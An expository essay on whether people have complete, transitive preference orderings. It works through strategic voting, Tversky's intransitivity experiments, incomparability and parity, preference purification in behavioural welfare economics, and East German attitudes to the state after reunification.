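Stating a ranking can take a very long time. There are *n*! = *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1 ways to rank *n* options without ties, so three options have 6 possible rankings and ten have more than 3.6 million. No yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings, so a full report takes log₂(*n*!) bits, where a bit is the information in one such answer. For ten options, that is about 22 bits.

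If a town council has to settle ten yes-or-no issues, such as whether to build a park, extend a bus route and raise the parking charge, it can combine the answers into 2¹⁰ = 1,024 packages. Specifying a full ranking of these packages takes about 8,770 bits. Even if Ruth answered a perfectly chosen yes-or-no question every ten seconds, she would need more than 24 hours without a break. With twenty issues there are over a million packages, and she would need more than six years.

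So a resident may have a full ranking even though nobody will ever give the council one. A resident who always wants the cheaper package has ranked all 1,024 by a rule that can be stated in a few words. It is harder to believe in rankings that follow no such rule, because the packages make 523,776 pairs and Ruth has never thought about most of them. She can plausibly have a settled way of comparing packages when they come up, and the defender claims that these comparisons would be consistent with one another if she made them.

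The council could ask about each issue separately, but this identifies Ruth's favourite package only if her answer on one issue doesn't depend on how the others are decided. If she wants the park only when the bus will stop there, she can't say whether she wants it until she knows about the bus.

Ruth may also fail to see her own ranking when a choice gets complicated. *Axiomatic Foundations for Satisficing Behavior* (Tyson 2005) models a chooser who has an ordering but perceives less of it on longer menus. (Satisficing is Herbert Simon's word for settling on something good enough.) Suppose Ruth ranks the park first, then housing, the market and a car park. From the first three, she picks the park. When offered all four, she notices only that the car park is the worst, so she would take any of the others. She might then pick the market from all four but not from the first three, which breaks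 contraction consistency although her ordering never changed.

Tyson assumes that if Ruth perceives a preference between two options on a long menu, she also perceives it on every shorter menu that contains both. This assumption makes his theory refutable. If Ruth rejected the car park from the long menu but was willing to take it when she compared it with each of the other options alone, no partly perceived ordering that meets the assumption could explain her choices.

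### Reasons to misreport

Even a resident who knows her own ranking may have a reason to hide it. Suppose Ruth, Pia and Tom rank the park, housing and the market as before, so that each has a different favourite, and all three put a car park last. The council gives three points for first place, two for second, one for third and none for fourth, and breaks ties by drawing lots.

| Ballots | Park | Housing | Market | Car park |
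|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three are honest | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Only Ruth moves the car park up to second | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| All three move the car park up to second | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

If the others are honest, Ruth gains by pretending to like the car park, because this takes points away from the park's real rivals. Pia and Tom can reason the same way. If all three pretend, the town gets the car park, which they all think is the worst option. Breaking ties in favour of housing would satisfy Pia, but Ruth and Tom would still have a reason to misreport.

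A cleverer scoring system wouldn't stop voters from gaining by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about voting rules that accept any rankings, always pick a single winner, and give each of at least three options some set of ballots on which it wins. Under any such rule, either one voter always gets the option she ranks highest among those that can win, or there is some situation in which a voter does better by misreporting her ranking. The theorem doesn't cover majority votes between two options, or rules that pick the top choice on a randomly drawn ballot. Voters have no reason to lie in either case, but the random draw leaves the result to chance.

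Elster used this kind of result against social choice theory. He pointed out that expressing a preference is an action, and that people's preferences presumably guide it as they guide any other action. He worried that an outcome could be efficient according to the ballots but not according to people's true preferences. The car park is an example, because no other option ranks above it on all three false ballots. Elster concluded that collective rationality and strategy-proofness (nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences) "stand and fall together".

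This is a serious objection to inferring preferences from ballots, but it isn't evidence that people lack ordered preferences. Ruth can vote tactically only because she knows that she ranks the park above the other options for the site.

### Order without amounts

Geologists can rank minerals by hardness by seeing which ones scratch which, though this test doesn't show how much harder one is than another. Ruth's ordering likewise doesn't require measuring how much more she prefers one option to another, or comparing her feelings with Tom's.

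An economist who can't find a common unit for measuring Ruth's and Tom's preferences therefore hasn't shown that either of them lacks an ordering. But this defence doesn't help Harsanyi or a cost-benefit analyst, who both need more than a ranking. Elster mentions vote trading as a partial remedy. If Ruth gives up her vote on the bus route in return for Tom's vote on the site, she shows that she cares more about the site. Elster thought vote trading had drawbacks, and it still doesn't provide a common unit for the two of them.

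People also have trouble noticing small differences, and in 1956 Duncan Luce studied how this affects their preferences. Suppose each cup of coffee in a row has one more grain of sugar than the last, and a drinker dislikes sugar but can't taste a difference of ten grains or fewer. She is indifferent between any cup and its neighbour, but she strongly prefers the first cup to the hundredth. Her indifference isn't transitive, so she doesn't have an ordering in the full sense. Her strict preferences are still transitive, because two noticeable differences in the same direction add up to a bigger one.

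An experimenter can even find an order that the taster herself can't taste. The taster can't tell cup 2 from either cup 1 or cup 12, but she can tell cup 1 from cup 12, which has eleven more grains. This puts cup 1 ahead of cup 2, although asking her to compare the two directly would not have shown it. The defender can use this as a good example of an ordering that a person can't state but somebody else can discover.

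It is less clear whether a council should act on differences too small for anyone to notice. If it ignores them, it could raise a charge by a few pence at a time, with no resident objecting to any single increase, until the charge reached a sum that all of them would have refused at the start.

### Tversky's circles

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, showed how thresholds can produce a real cycle of preferences when options differ in two ways. Suppose an employer prefers the applicant with the higher intelligence test score, but because the test is unreliable, she sensibly picks the more experienced applicant when the scores are within three points. Applicant X scores 120 and has six years' experience, Y scores 123 and has four, and Z scores 126 and has two. She picks X over Y and Y over Z for their experience, but Z over X for the test score.

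To see whether people really choose like this, Tversky built five gambles in which a slightly better chance of winning came with a slightly smaller prize:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

He showed the chances as black sectors on a disc, without numbers, so that neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to pay. Eighteen Harvard undergraduates took a preliminary test, and he kept the eight who usually chose the gamble with the bigger prize when comparing neighbours but preferred E to A. Over five weeks, each of the eight then chose twenty times between every pair.

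One student chose A over B 75 per cent of the time, B over C 85 per cent, C over D 80 per cent and D over E 85 per cent, but chose E over A 85 per cent of the time. Six of the eight participants had cycles in their majority choices. One said he chose the bigger prize when the chances of winning were close and the better chance when they weren't. When Tversky asked whether this might make his preferences intransitive, the participant said he didn't think so, but wasn't sure.

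Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, doubt that such majorities reveal a cyclic preference. They imagine a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two places to meet. She picks the alumni centre over the library two thirds of the time, the library over the coffee shop two thirds of the time, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre two thirds of the time. She always picks the closer place. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and distance gives her a consistent ranking on each day. The three rankings conflict in the same way as those of Ruth, Pia and Tom.

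Any ranking of A, B and C can agree with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", because all three together make a circle. Suppose a person always answers from some ranking, which may vary, but she uses the different rankings in the same proportions for every question. Then the percentages of the time she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 200.

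Suppose somebody chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 60 per cent of the time. These proportions add up to 1.8, below the limit of 2, so a mixture of transitive rankings can produce them. For instance, she could hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often for a total of 80 per cent of the time, and their reverses, CBA, ACB and BAC, equally often for the other 20 per cent. Each of the three choices then has probability 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.6.

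People whose choices look orderly can also fail the test. Suppose a second adviser takes A over B and B over C 90 per cent of the time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. Her majority choices rank A first, B second and C third. But she takes C over A 30 per cent of the time, so her percentages for A over B, B over C and C over A total 210, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

Tversky's student took E over A 85 per cent of the time, A over C 70 per cent and C over E 60 per cent, which adds up to 215 and is over the limit. But Regenwetter and colleagues calculate that, with only twenty choices per pair, a person within the limits would produce results this far outside them about a third of the time. Six of the eight students exceeded at least one limit, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. The researchers then repeated the experiment with updated prizes, two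 further sets of gambles and 18 unscreened undergraduates. Only one of these students significantly exceeded the limits, in two of the three sets.

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence for cycles was weak but objected to the test. Suppose somebody answers all three questions once in each of a hundred rounds. In 60 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 40 she makes the opposite three choices. Her overall percentages are exactly the same as those of the person with the mixture of rankings, so she passes the test even though her answers are not transitive in any round.

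Birnbaum's remedy is to record each round as a whole and ask each question twice within it to estimate how often people slip. If somebody contradicts herself on 18 per cent of the repeated questions, she slips about 10 per cent of the time, because the probability of slipping on exactly one of two answers is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. If her ranking is transitive, she should then complete any particular circle in at most 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8 per cent, of the rounds. If she does so in half of them, slips aren't the explanation. Tversky's data no longer exist in a form that allows this check.

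Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, revived part of Tversky's claim by reanalysing his experiment and four replications. They tested two models of how people compare gambles one feature at a time. In the first, a person weighs the difference in chances against the difference in prizes. In the second, the difference in chances matters only by whether it passes a threshold, so she may go by the prizes when the chances are close and by the chances when they aren't. Under either model her preferences can form a cycle, depending on the weights or the threshold. Versions that break the 200 per cent limit fitted best for 18 (20 per cent) of the 90 people with usable data. A Bayesian comparison of how well the models predict the choices strongly supported such versions for 27 (30 per cent). These shares are probably too high for people in general,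 because two of the experiments kept only participants who seemed prone to cycles. If the 26 people screened out all had transitive preferences, the shares fall to 15.5 and 23.3 per cent.

So a substantial minority probably do have cyclic preferences about gambles that Tversky designed to produce them, while most people's choices are compatible with a ranking at each moment. But a ranking at each moment is much less than one lasting ranking. If the university wanted to build the adviser a permanent meeting room, it couldn't choose a location from her daily rankings, because for any location there is another that she ranks higher on most days. The town has the same difficulty with a resident whose ranking of uses for the site depends on her mood, since it can't switch the site between a park and a market whenever her mood changes.

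### Neither better nor equal

Participants in most of these experiments had to choose one gamble or the other. Regenwetter and colleagues point out that this forces completeness on the data, because someone with no preference still has to pick. Outside the laboratory, people often say they can't rank two options, and they don't always mean that both are equally good.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother. The student found neither option better. To see whether he thought them equal, we can improve one slightly, for example by making him a little more useful to the Free French. If he had thought them equal, he should now prefer to leave. If he still can't rank them, he didn't think them equal, and his preferences are incomplete. Philosophers call this the small-improvement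 argument.

An inability to notice small differences could produce the same result. Suppose a resident called Lena can't rank a park against a market, and still can't after imagining the park with a pond, which she finds noticeably better than the park without one. The plain park may be slightly worse than the market and the park with a pond slightly better, with both differences too small for her to detect. In that case, a second improvement as noticeable as the first, such as a playground, must make her prefer the park. If she still has no preference after the pond, the playground and a café, a single threshold like the coffee drinker's can't explain it. A larger threshold that applies only when she compares very different things still might.

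Other philosophers hold that one option is better, or that the two are equal, and that the student doesn't know which. Wang replies that the choice would stay hard even if the student could predict all the consequences exactly. That is true, but it doesn't refute the objection, because the student may know every consequence and still not know how much each one matters.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that such options are comparable. In her best-known example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and a slight improvement in either wouldn't change that, so they weren't equals. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor, whom Chang calls Talentlessi. We can imagine a series of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly better than the last. Chang argues that such a small step can't turn a sculptor who is comparable with Mozart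 into one who isn't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Since neither was better and they weren't equals, she says they were "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

The argument seems to have the same flaw as the one that removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. But parity and incomparability create much the same problem for a council, because both leave it without a complete ordering.

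Sen thought people could choose sensibly without a complete ranking. He distinguished a best option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal option, to which no other is preferred. If Lena ranks both the park and the market above a car park but can't rank them against each other, both are maximal but neither is best. Sen's example was the donkey in the old story that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which is better. It could sensibly have chosen either haystack, since both are maximal and starving is worse than either.

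A rule that gives people only maximal options can still leave them worse off over time. Suppose the council plans a park with a pond, switches to a market, and then switches to a park without a pond. Lena didn't prefer the old plan to the new one at either switch, yet she ends up with a park she ranks below the original. To protect her, the council has to take into account the plans it has already given up.

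A planner who gives each option a single score can't record incompleteness, since any two scores either rank the options or tie them. Wang criticises AI systems that maximise such a score for this reason. Some systems instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives. This doesn't solve the problem, because the list may contain pairs of options that are equal, pairs that nobody can rank, and pairs in which one is obviously better. For example, if enjoying cake is one of the objectives, the list could include both saving thousands of lives and eating a piece of cake.

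### Preferences made by choosing

Wang and Chang agree that people can sometimes settle a hard choice by deliberating, and so form a new preference without learning any new facts. Buchanan, Brennan's co-author, made a much stronger claim in *Order Defined in the Process of its Emergence* (1982), that nobody brings a finished ordering to the market.

Buchanan argued that a person's utility function comes into being through choosing. An economist can afterwards describe people as if they had maximised some function, but people don't know what they will choose until they start trading, so even an omniscient planner couldn't know it in advance and copy the result. Buchanan therefore thought economists conceded too much when they praised markets for achieving what a planner who knew everybody's utility function would achieve. The only exception he allowed was a world without free will. Many philosophers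 would deny that predictability rules out free will, because we can often predict that an honest friend will refuse a bribe without thinking her any less free.

Rizzo (2013), in *James M. Buchanan*, describes choice as the last phase in creating a preference, during which a person also slowly changes. He concludes that freedom of choice matters because it expresses a person's autonomy, whether or not it satisfies preferences she already had.

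Their account fits some choices much better than others. Ruth knows which bus she will take before she gets to the stop. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, most people made the same choice between two bets eight times. Buchanan could answer that the first choice created the preference and the rest repeated it, but he would also have to explain why a person's separate choices fit together as well as they do. Rizzo similarly asks revealed preference theorists what makes people's choices transitive if preferences don't exist before people choose. Buchanan's view is more convincing about the empty site, which most residents have never had to think about and will vote on only once.

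### When an ordering is any use

If Buchanan is right, the council can't base its plan on orderings that don't exist yet. It is hardly better off if the orderings exist but no evidence reveals them, because it can't tell which plan people prefer.

A hidden ordering may still support a rule that leaves the choice to the person. Suppose the council wants to give every household a tree. It could send out a questionnaire, or it could let people walk round a nursery and pick one. If Ruth can't describe the tree she wants but will recognise it when she sees it, the nursery serves her better. She doesn't have to rank all the trees, say how much she likes them or worry about what the neighbours will put on their forms. But this works because each household can have its own tree. The site can hold only one project, so residents have to report their preferences for somebody to combine them.

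Letting Ruth choose at the nursery won't satisfy her preference ordering if she wouldn't act on that ordering even with all the trees in front of her.

The defender also has to say what evidence would prove her wrong. She can claim several different things about a person's ordering, and some are much easier to test than others:

| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The person has one ordering and never slips | A single cycle |
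| She has one ordering but sometimes slips | More cycles than her rate of slips can explain |
| Her ordering varies, but not with the question | Three percentages that add up to clearly more than 200 |
| Her ordering may change with the question | Nothing |

The second claim is weaker the more often it allows people to slip. Regenwetter and colleagues mention a study that explained cycles away as errors, but had to assume that people slipped more than a quarter of the time on some questions. They find a theory unsatisfying if it allows error rates close to a half, because a person who slips half the time might as well be choosing at random.

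The last claim is compatible with any set of answers. Omar always takes the park over housing, housing over the market and the market over the park, so his percentages add up to 300, over the limit and the highest total possible. But a defender could say that he ranks the options by quiet when asked about the park and housing, by homes when asked about housing and the market, and by money when asked about the market and the park. Each answer then comes from a consistent ordering. She can also account for any answers if she may redescribe the options without limit. Either way, she can still say that Omar's preferences are well ordered, but the council won't know what he wants it to build.

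## Can distorted preferences be corrected before they are counted?

A council that can't rely on its residents' answers might try to correct them before counting them. Harsanyi built such a correction into his utilitarianism. He distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which show in her behaviour, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He thought social utility should depend on true preferences. If a resident votes against housing only because she wrongly believes that the site floods, Harsanyi would count her as a supporter.

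Harsanyi also excluded preferences that come from antisocial motives such as sadism, envy and resentment, however well informed the person is. Suppose twenty residents would each gain 1 unit of utility from seeing the council evict a family they dislike, and the family would lose 15 units. If the council counts every preference, eviction produces a net gain of 5 units. If it excludes the residents' spiteful preferences, only the family's loss of 15 remains. Harsanyi argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of malice.

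The political philosopher Robert Goodin called this filtering "laundering preferences". Laundering changes what goes into a decision, whereas a constitutional right blocks certain results whatever people prefer. A right against arbitrary eviction would protect the family without anyone asking why the neighbours wanted them gone. To launder the neighbours' preferences, the council has to find out their reasons, because somebody who is kept awake by noise may tick the same box as somebody who simply hates the family.

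Correcting a resident's false belief is meant to give her what she herself would want, while excluding her spite overrules her for the sake of other people. Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, leaves such moral exclusions out of his account of welfare because he thinks economists have no special expertise in them. The recent dispute among economists is mostly about mistakes such as false beliefs.

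### The cake at the front of the counter

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein brought the idea into public policy with their book *Nudge* (2008). To nudge people is to present their options differently without removing any. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so she can't avoid influencing them. Thaler and Sunstein want her to make the customers better off "as judged by themselves". But in an earlier article they had said that such customers lack well-formed preferences, so it is unclear whose judgment she should follow.

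Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, find the answer in Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a bad decision, which is one that people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. On this definition, the director should work out what her customers would choose under those conditions. This is preference purification, which replaces people's actual preferences with those they would have without error or bias.

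Purification works well when a person's aim is clear. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the price list confused her, she has made a mistake, and Infante and colleagues agree. Other cases are harder. In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier. Hunger today is a poor reason for wanting a Mars bar a week later, but this doesn't show whether the workers who chose Mars bars or the ones who chose apples made a mistake.

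To decide such cases, Infante and colleagues imagine a customer called SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. Otherwise he is just like Joe, an ordinary man who takes cake when the cake is at the front and fruit when the fruit is. They argue that SuperReasoner might do the same:

1. He knows exactly how the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
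2. These facts may not settle which is better for him, because nobody has shown that there is a formula for weighing health against enjoyment.
3. He shares Joe's feelings, so he is inclined to take whichever is at the front.
4. If his reasons leave the matter open, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following his inclination.
5. His choices may therefore depend on the display, and Joe's need not be mistakes.

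On their account, purification assumes that there is a rational agent inside Joe, with complete and consistent preferences, and that Joe's psychology prevents this agent from acting on them. Psychologists can explain why the display affects Joe, but they have found no such agent. Thaler and Sunstein describe the mind as having a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one. The slow system can't be assumed to be the rational agent, because it may only help the fast one when it has difficulty, and may be unable to settle every choice consistently by itself.

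A defender of purification could challenge step 2 by arguing that a fully rational person must have a preference between any two options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent one between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. But the director wants to know what Joe prefers, and she can't learn that from a preference an imaginary person would have invented.

### Tidying up a patient's answers

Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed a numerical form of purification for a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but her answers don't fit expected utility theory, which the economists consider the right standard. They would estimate how far she distorts probabilities and how much extra weight she gives to losses, remove both from the model, and use the corrected model to choose her treatment.

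Infante and colleagues try this out on a puzzle devised by the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. They also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of $500,000 be 1 and that of $2.5 million be *u*. A person who maximises expected utility takes the certain $500,000 only if

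1 > 0.10*u* + 0.89, which means that 0.11 > 0.10*u*.

But she takes the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million only if 0.10*u* > 0.11, so she can't do both.

Bleichrodt and his co-authors would treat her as if she had misjudged the probabilities by giving too much weight to the step from 99 per cent to certainty. But the experimenter has just told her the probabilities, and she could repeat them correctly. The statistician Leonard Savage had the same two preferences, and felt he had to give one up to be consistent with his own theory. After redescribing the gambles as tickets in a lottery, he gave up his preference for the 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million. He would have been equally consistent with the theory if he had kept that preference and given up the one for the certain $500,000.

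Infante and colleagues don't object to the doctor adjusting her patient's answers to fit a model she can use, a step they call regularisation. She has to decide somehow, and the model may help, but she shouldn't claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted. A council could regularise its residents' answers too, but a resident who disliked the result could fairly say that the council had chosen it for her.

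### Joe in front of the mirror

Hausman, who gave purification its name, values purified preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. He answered the objection that purification assumes an agent inside the person by arguing that we can sometimes tell what someone wants without assuming this. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, then health and appearance evidently matter more to him than sweets.

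Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets depend on context as well. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but if he had arrived at the cafeteria with too little money for cake, he might have regretted having to eat the fruit. He thinks that health and small pleasures both matter, and that people shouldn't always stick to their resolutions. How he balances these depends on where he is. Anyone who uses his regret at the mirror to correct his choice in the cafeteria is assuming that he judges correctly only at the mirror.

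This answer to Hausman works best if Joe regrets eating cake about as much as he regrets missing it. If he regrets eating cake for days but regrets missing it for only a minute, Hausman has good evidence, although somebody must still decide that lasting regret counts for more than brief longing. Most people would probably accept that.

Hausman also suggested running experiments that present the options without bias. Preference reversals make that difficult, because neither choosing between bets nor pricing them is obviously the biased method.

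Another defence gives up the perfect reasoner. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Purification that aims only at structural rationality needs no agent inside Joe. But Joe's choices would be consistent if he always got fruit or if he always got cake, so the director can't use consistency to decide which to put at the front.

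Sunstein's own reply was more practical. In a 2021 response to critics of his book *The Community of Advantage*, Sugden paraphrases Sunstein as saying that people's errors are so obvious and important that nobody needs a definition of error. *Behavioral welfare economics* similarly expresses hope for an "incompletely theorized agreement", a principle people can accept while disagreeing about fundamentals. Such an agreement is easy to reach about the electricity tariff but harder to reach about the cake, because even Joe's own view changes with the time of day.

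### Ranking only what never conflicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without true preferences. They describe a choice situation as a menu *S* together with a condition *d*, such as the order of the options or the choice of default. The condition may affect what a person chooses, but the planner treats it as irrelevant to how good the options are. Let *C(S, d)* be what the person chooses in that situation. Then *x* ranks above *y* if and only if

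*y* is not in *C(S, d)* for any admissible situation (*S*, *d*) in which *S* contains both *x* and *y*.

In other words, she never takes *y* when she could have had *x*. She doesn't have to take *x* every time, because the menu may include something she likes better than either.

Suppose the council prints two leaflets about the empty site. They contain the same facts, but one opens with health and the other with trade. A resident called Sam chooses like this:

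| Menu | After the health leaflet | After the trade leaflet |
|---|---|---|
| Park, market | Park | Market |
| Park, car park | Park | Park |
| Market, car park | Market | Market |
| Park, market, car park | Park | Market |

Sam never chooses the car park when the park is available, so the park ranks above it. The market ranks above the car park for the same reason. But he chooses the park over the market after one leaflet and the market over the park after the other, so the criterion doesn't rank those two. The council can conclude only that it shouldn't build a car park for Sam's sake.

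Suppose a third leaflet opens with how hard it is to park in town. After reading it, Sam still chooses the park whenever he can, but he chooses the car park over the market. The market then no longer ranks above the car park, and the only comparison left is that the park ranks above the car park. If a fourth leaflet made him choose the car park whenever it was an option, no comparison would remain. Adding a situation can remove a pair from the ranking but never add one. The criterion is therefore most informative about people whose choices hardly depend on context, who need it least. Bernheim and Rangel tell the planner to "live with whatever ambiguity remains".

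Knowing only the range of what something is worth to a person is sometimes enough to make a decision. Bernheim describes someone who will accept anywhere from $3 to $5 for an object, depending on how the question is framed. He concludes that owning it is worth at least $3 to her and no more than $5. If a council could give her the object through a public project costing $2, the project would clearly be worthwhile, and at $6 it clearly would not. At $4 the council would have to decide on other grounds.

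The criterion also removes Omar's circle. Suppose he takes the park when all three uses are on offer. The park then ranks above housing and housing ranks above the market, but the park and the market are unranked, because he takes the park from all three and the market when only those two are on offer. Bernheim and Rangel prove that their ranking never forms a circle, as long as the admissible situations cover every finite menu and the person always chooses something.

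This achieves less than it seems to, because the criterion never ranks what a person chooses from a menu below anything else on that menu. If Omar had chosen housing from the three options, housing would have ranked first. The council has learned what Omar picks when he sees all the options, but not whether he had any reason to pick it.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that, if every choice counts and markets are perfectly competitive, no feasible outcome ranks above the market outcome for everybody, however oddly consumers choose. But when context strongly affects choices, their criterion ranks few outcomes above any others. If every consumer were like Sam after four leaflets, any feasible outcome would pass the same test as the market outcome.

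### Choosing which choices to ignore

To get a fuller ranking, the council can declare some situations inadmissible. With the original two leaflets, the park ranks above the market if the council ignores what Sam chose after reading about trade, and below it if the council ignores what he chose after reading about health. The ranking attributed to Sam therefore depends on whoever decides which leaflet misled him.

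Bernheim and Rangel would exclude choices made in a situation only when there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. Suppose a man chooses one thing when he hears his options described, and another when he has to read part of the description in a dark room. They would go by the choice he made after listening. They also mention American visitors to Britain who step off the kerb after looking only to the left, even though they know that traffic comes from the right and don't want to be run over. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as a mistake if the person made it in a suspect situation and her choices in sound situations contradict it.

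They doubt that a person can settle which of her own choices should count. Suppose Joe orders fruit if he chooses the day before and cake if he chooses at the counter. If we ask him which choice he would rather live by, he has to answer before lunch, when the cake is not in front of him. His answer is another choice made at a distance, so it isn't a neutral test of whether choices made at a distance are better.

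Bernheim later defended this narrow idea of a mistake by distinguishing direct judgments, which are about outcomes a person cares about for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which are about the means of getting them. In his example, Norma prefers apples to pears and has to choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears. She takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as holding bananas. Opening the boxes would show that her indirect judgment was wrong. But if she knows what apples and pears are like and still prefers apples, Bernheim sees no objective ground for overruling her.

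He thinks people probably weigh the aspects of their experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and he doesn't assume that Norma already has a finished ranking. Much of the inner-agent objection therefore doesn't apply to him, since he needs to know what is in the boxes but not what a perfectly rational Norma would want. Sugden grants that correcting her may be unobjectionable.

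Sugden is less happy with an experiment Bernheim worked on. The researchers asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions, one giving the final payout and the other the rate of return. If someone didn't understand compound interest, the researchers trusted her answer about the payout and treated her answer about the rate as open to error. Sugden objects that the two descriptions are like two languages, neither more correct than the other. He also doubts that an untrained saver works out a future sum and then decides what it is worth to her now. If she doesn't, she may have no false belief to correct.

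Some savers surely have one. At 8 per cent a year, £100 grows to about £1,006 in thirty years, but a saver who forgets that interest earns interest will expect £340. If she turns the investment down because £340 isn't enough, she has made the same kind of mistake as Norma. If she never had a figure in mind, Sugden's doubt still applies, though an adviser could tell her the correct figure and ask again.

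The philosopher Johanna Thoma has proposed another way to keep purified preferences. She defines them as the preferences a person would reach by ideal, well-informed reasoning from their current interests, as that person sees them. Sugden replies that a person's sense of what matters may be as changeable as their choice of lunch. He suspects that context dependence "goes all the way down". Bernheim's criterion can accommodate this by leaving more pairs of options unranked, but that would not help a council that needs complete orderings.

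Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *Old Chicago against Static Welfare Economics*, question whether anyone should be looking for such orderings. They attribute to Buchanan and the economist Frank Knight the view that well-integrated preferences are "an intellectual construct" and can't be the standard for judging welfare. On this view, the only stable thing is people's urge to have better preferences, which they can only vaguely describe, so exploring and contradicting oneself are a normal part of choosing. A council that accepted this view might let stallholders use the empty site for a summer so that residents could find out what a market is like. It would still have to hold the vote in the autumn, and some residents might be as undecided as before.

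### The well-informed fox

Elster's fox would pass most of these filters. Full information helps if he dislikes the grapes only because he believes they are sour, since he may want them again once he learns they are sweet. But he may know they are sweet and have lost interest in them anyway. Careful reasoning won't restore that interest, and self-control makes it easier to go without. Not wanting grapes isn't antisocial. Consistency tests don't help either, because the usual axioms, as *Standard rationality versus inclusive rationality* points out, restrict how preferences fit together, not what any single preference is for. Bernheim would presumably treat the fox's indifference as a direct judgment and defer to it.

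Bernheim and Rangel's criterion does slightly better, almost by accident. Suppose the fox used to eat the grapes when he could reach them, and now walks away when the farmer offers him a ladder. If the planner ignores when each choice was made and counts both, the criterion doesn't rank eating the grapes against going without. The farmer then can't use it to show that keeping the fox out does the fox no harm. But, like Elster's own condition on reversed preferences, the criterion doesn't distinguish the fox from the farm labourer who learned to like the city, and it can't help someone who never had the option.

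A stricter filter might discard every preference that a constraint produced. But the injured violinist's preference for teaching should count when someone is finding pupils for her, and not when the surgeon is defending himself. A filter applied before anyone has decided what the preferences will be used for must either keep hers for both purposes or discard it for both.

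## Can rules be justified when they change the preferences of those they govern?

The violinist's change of heart affects one person, but laws and constitutions apply to everybody and can last for generations, so they could change what people want on a much larger scale. A government that defends a law by pointing to its popularity may then be citing support that the law itself created.

### Germany after the Wall

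Germany was one country until 1945. Bargaining among the Allies and the positions of their armies determined the border between the communist East and the capitalist West, not what Germans wanted. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used the division to test whether a political system shapes preferences. They used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 to compare people who had lived in the East before reunification in 1990 with people who had lived in the West. Respondents said who should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people who need care.

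Decades under an intrusive state seem to have increased East Germans' support for state provision rather than put them off it. In 1997 an East German was 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely than a West German of similar age, income, education and occupation to want the state to be wholly or mostly responsible for it. The gap was widest among people who had lived longest under communism. It was 21 to 49 points for those born by 1930, depending on the question, and 3 to 11 points for those born after 1975.

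Self-interest explains about a quarter of the gap, because the East was poorer and received large transfers from the rest of the country. The rest shrank slowly. By 2002 the difference had fallen by 2.3 to 6.9 points. About two thirds of that fall came from individuals changing their views, and one third from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln calculated that at this pace the gap would close 20 to 40 years after reunification. That now looks optimistic, because answers to the same survey questions in 2017 showed that the gap had hardly narrowed since 2002, except over unemployment.

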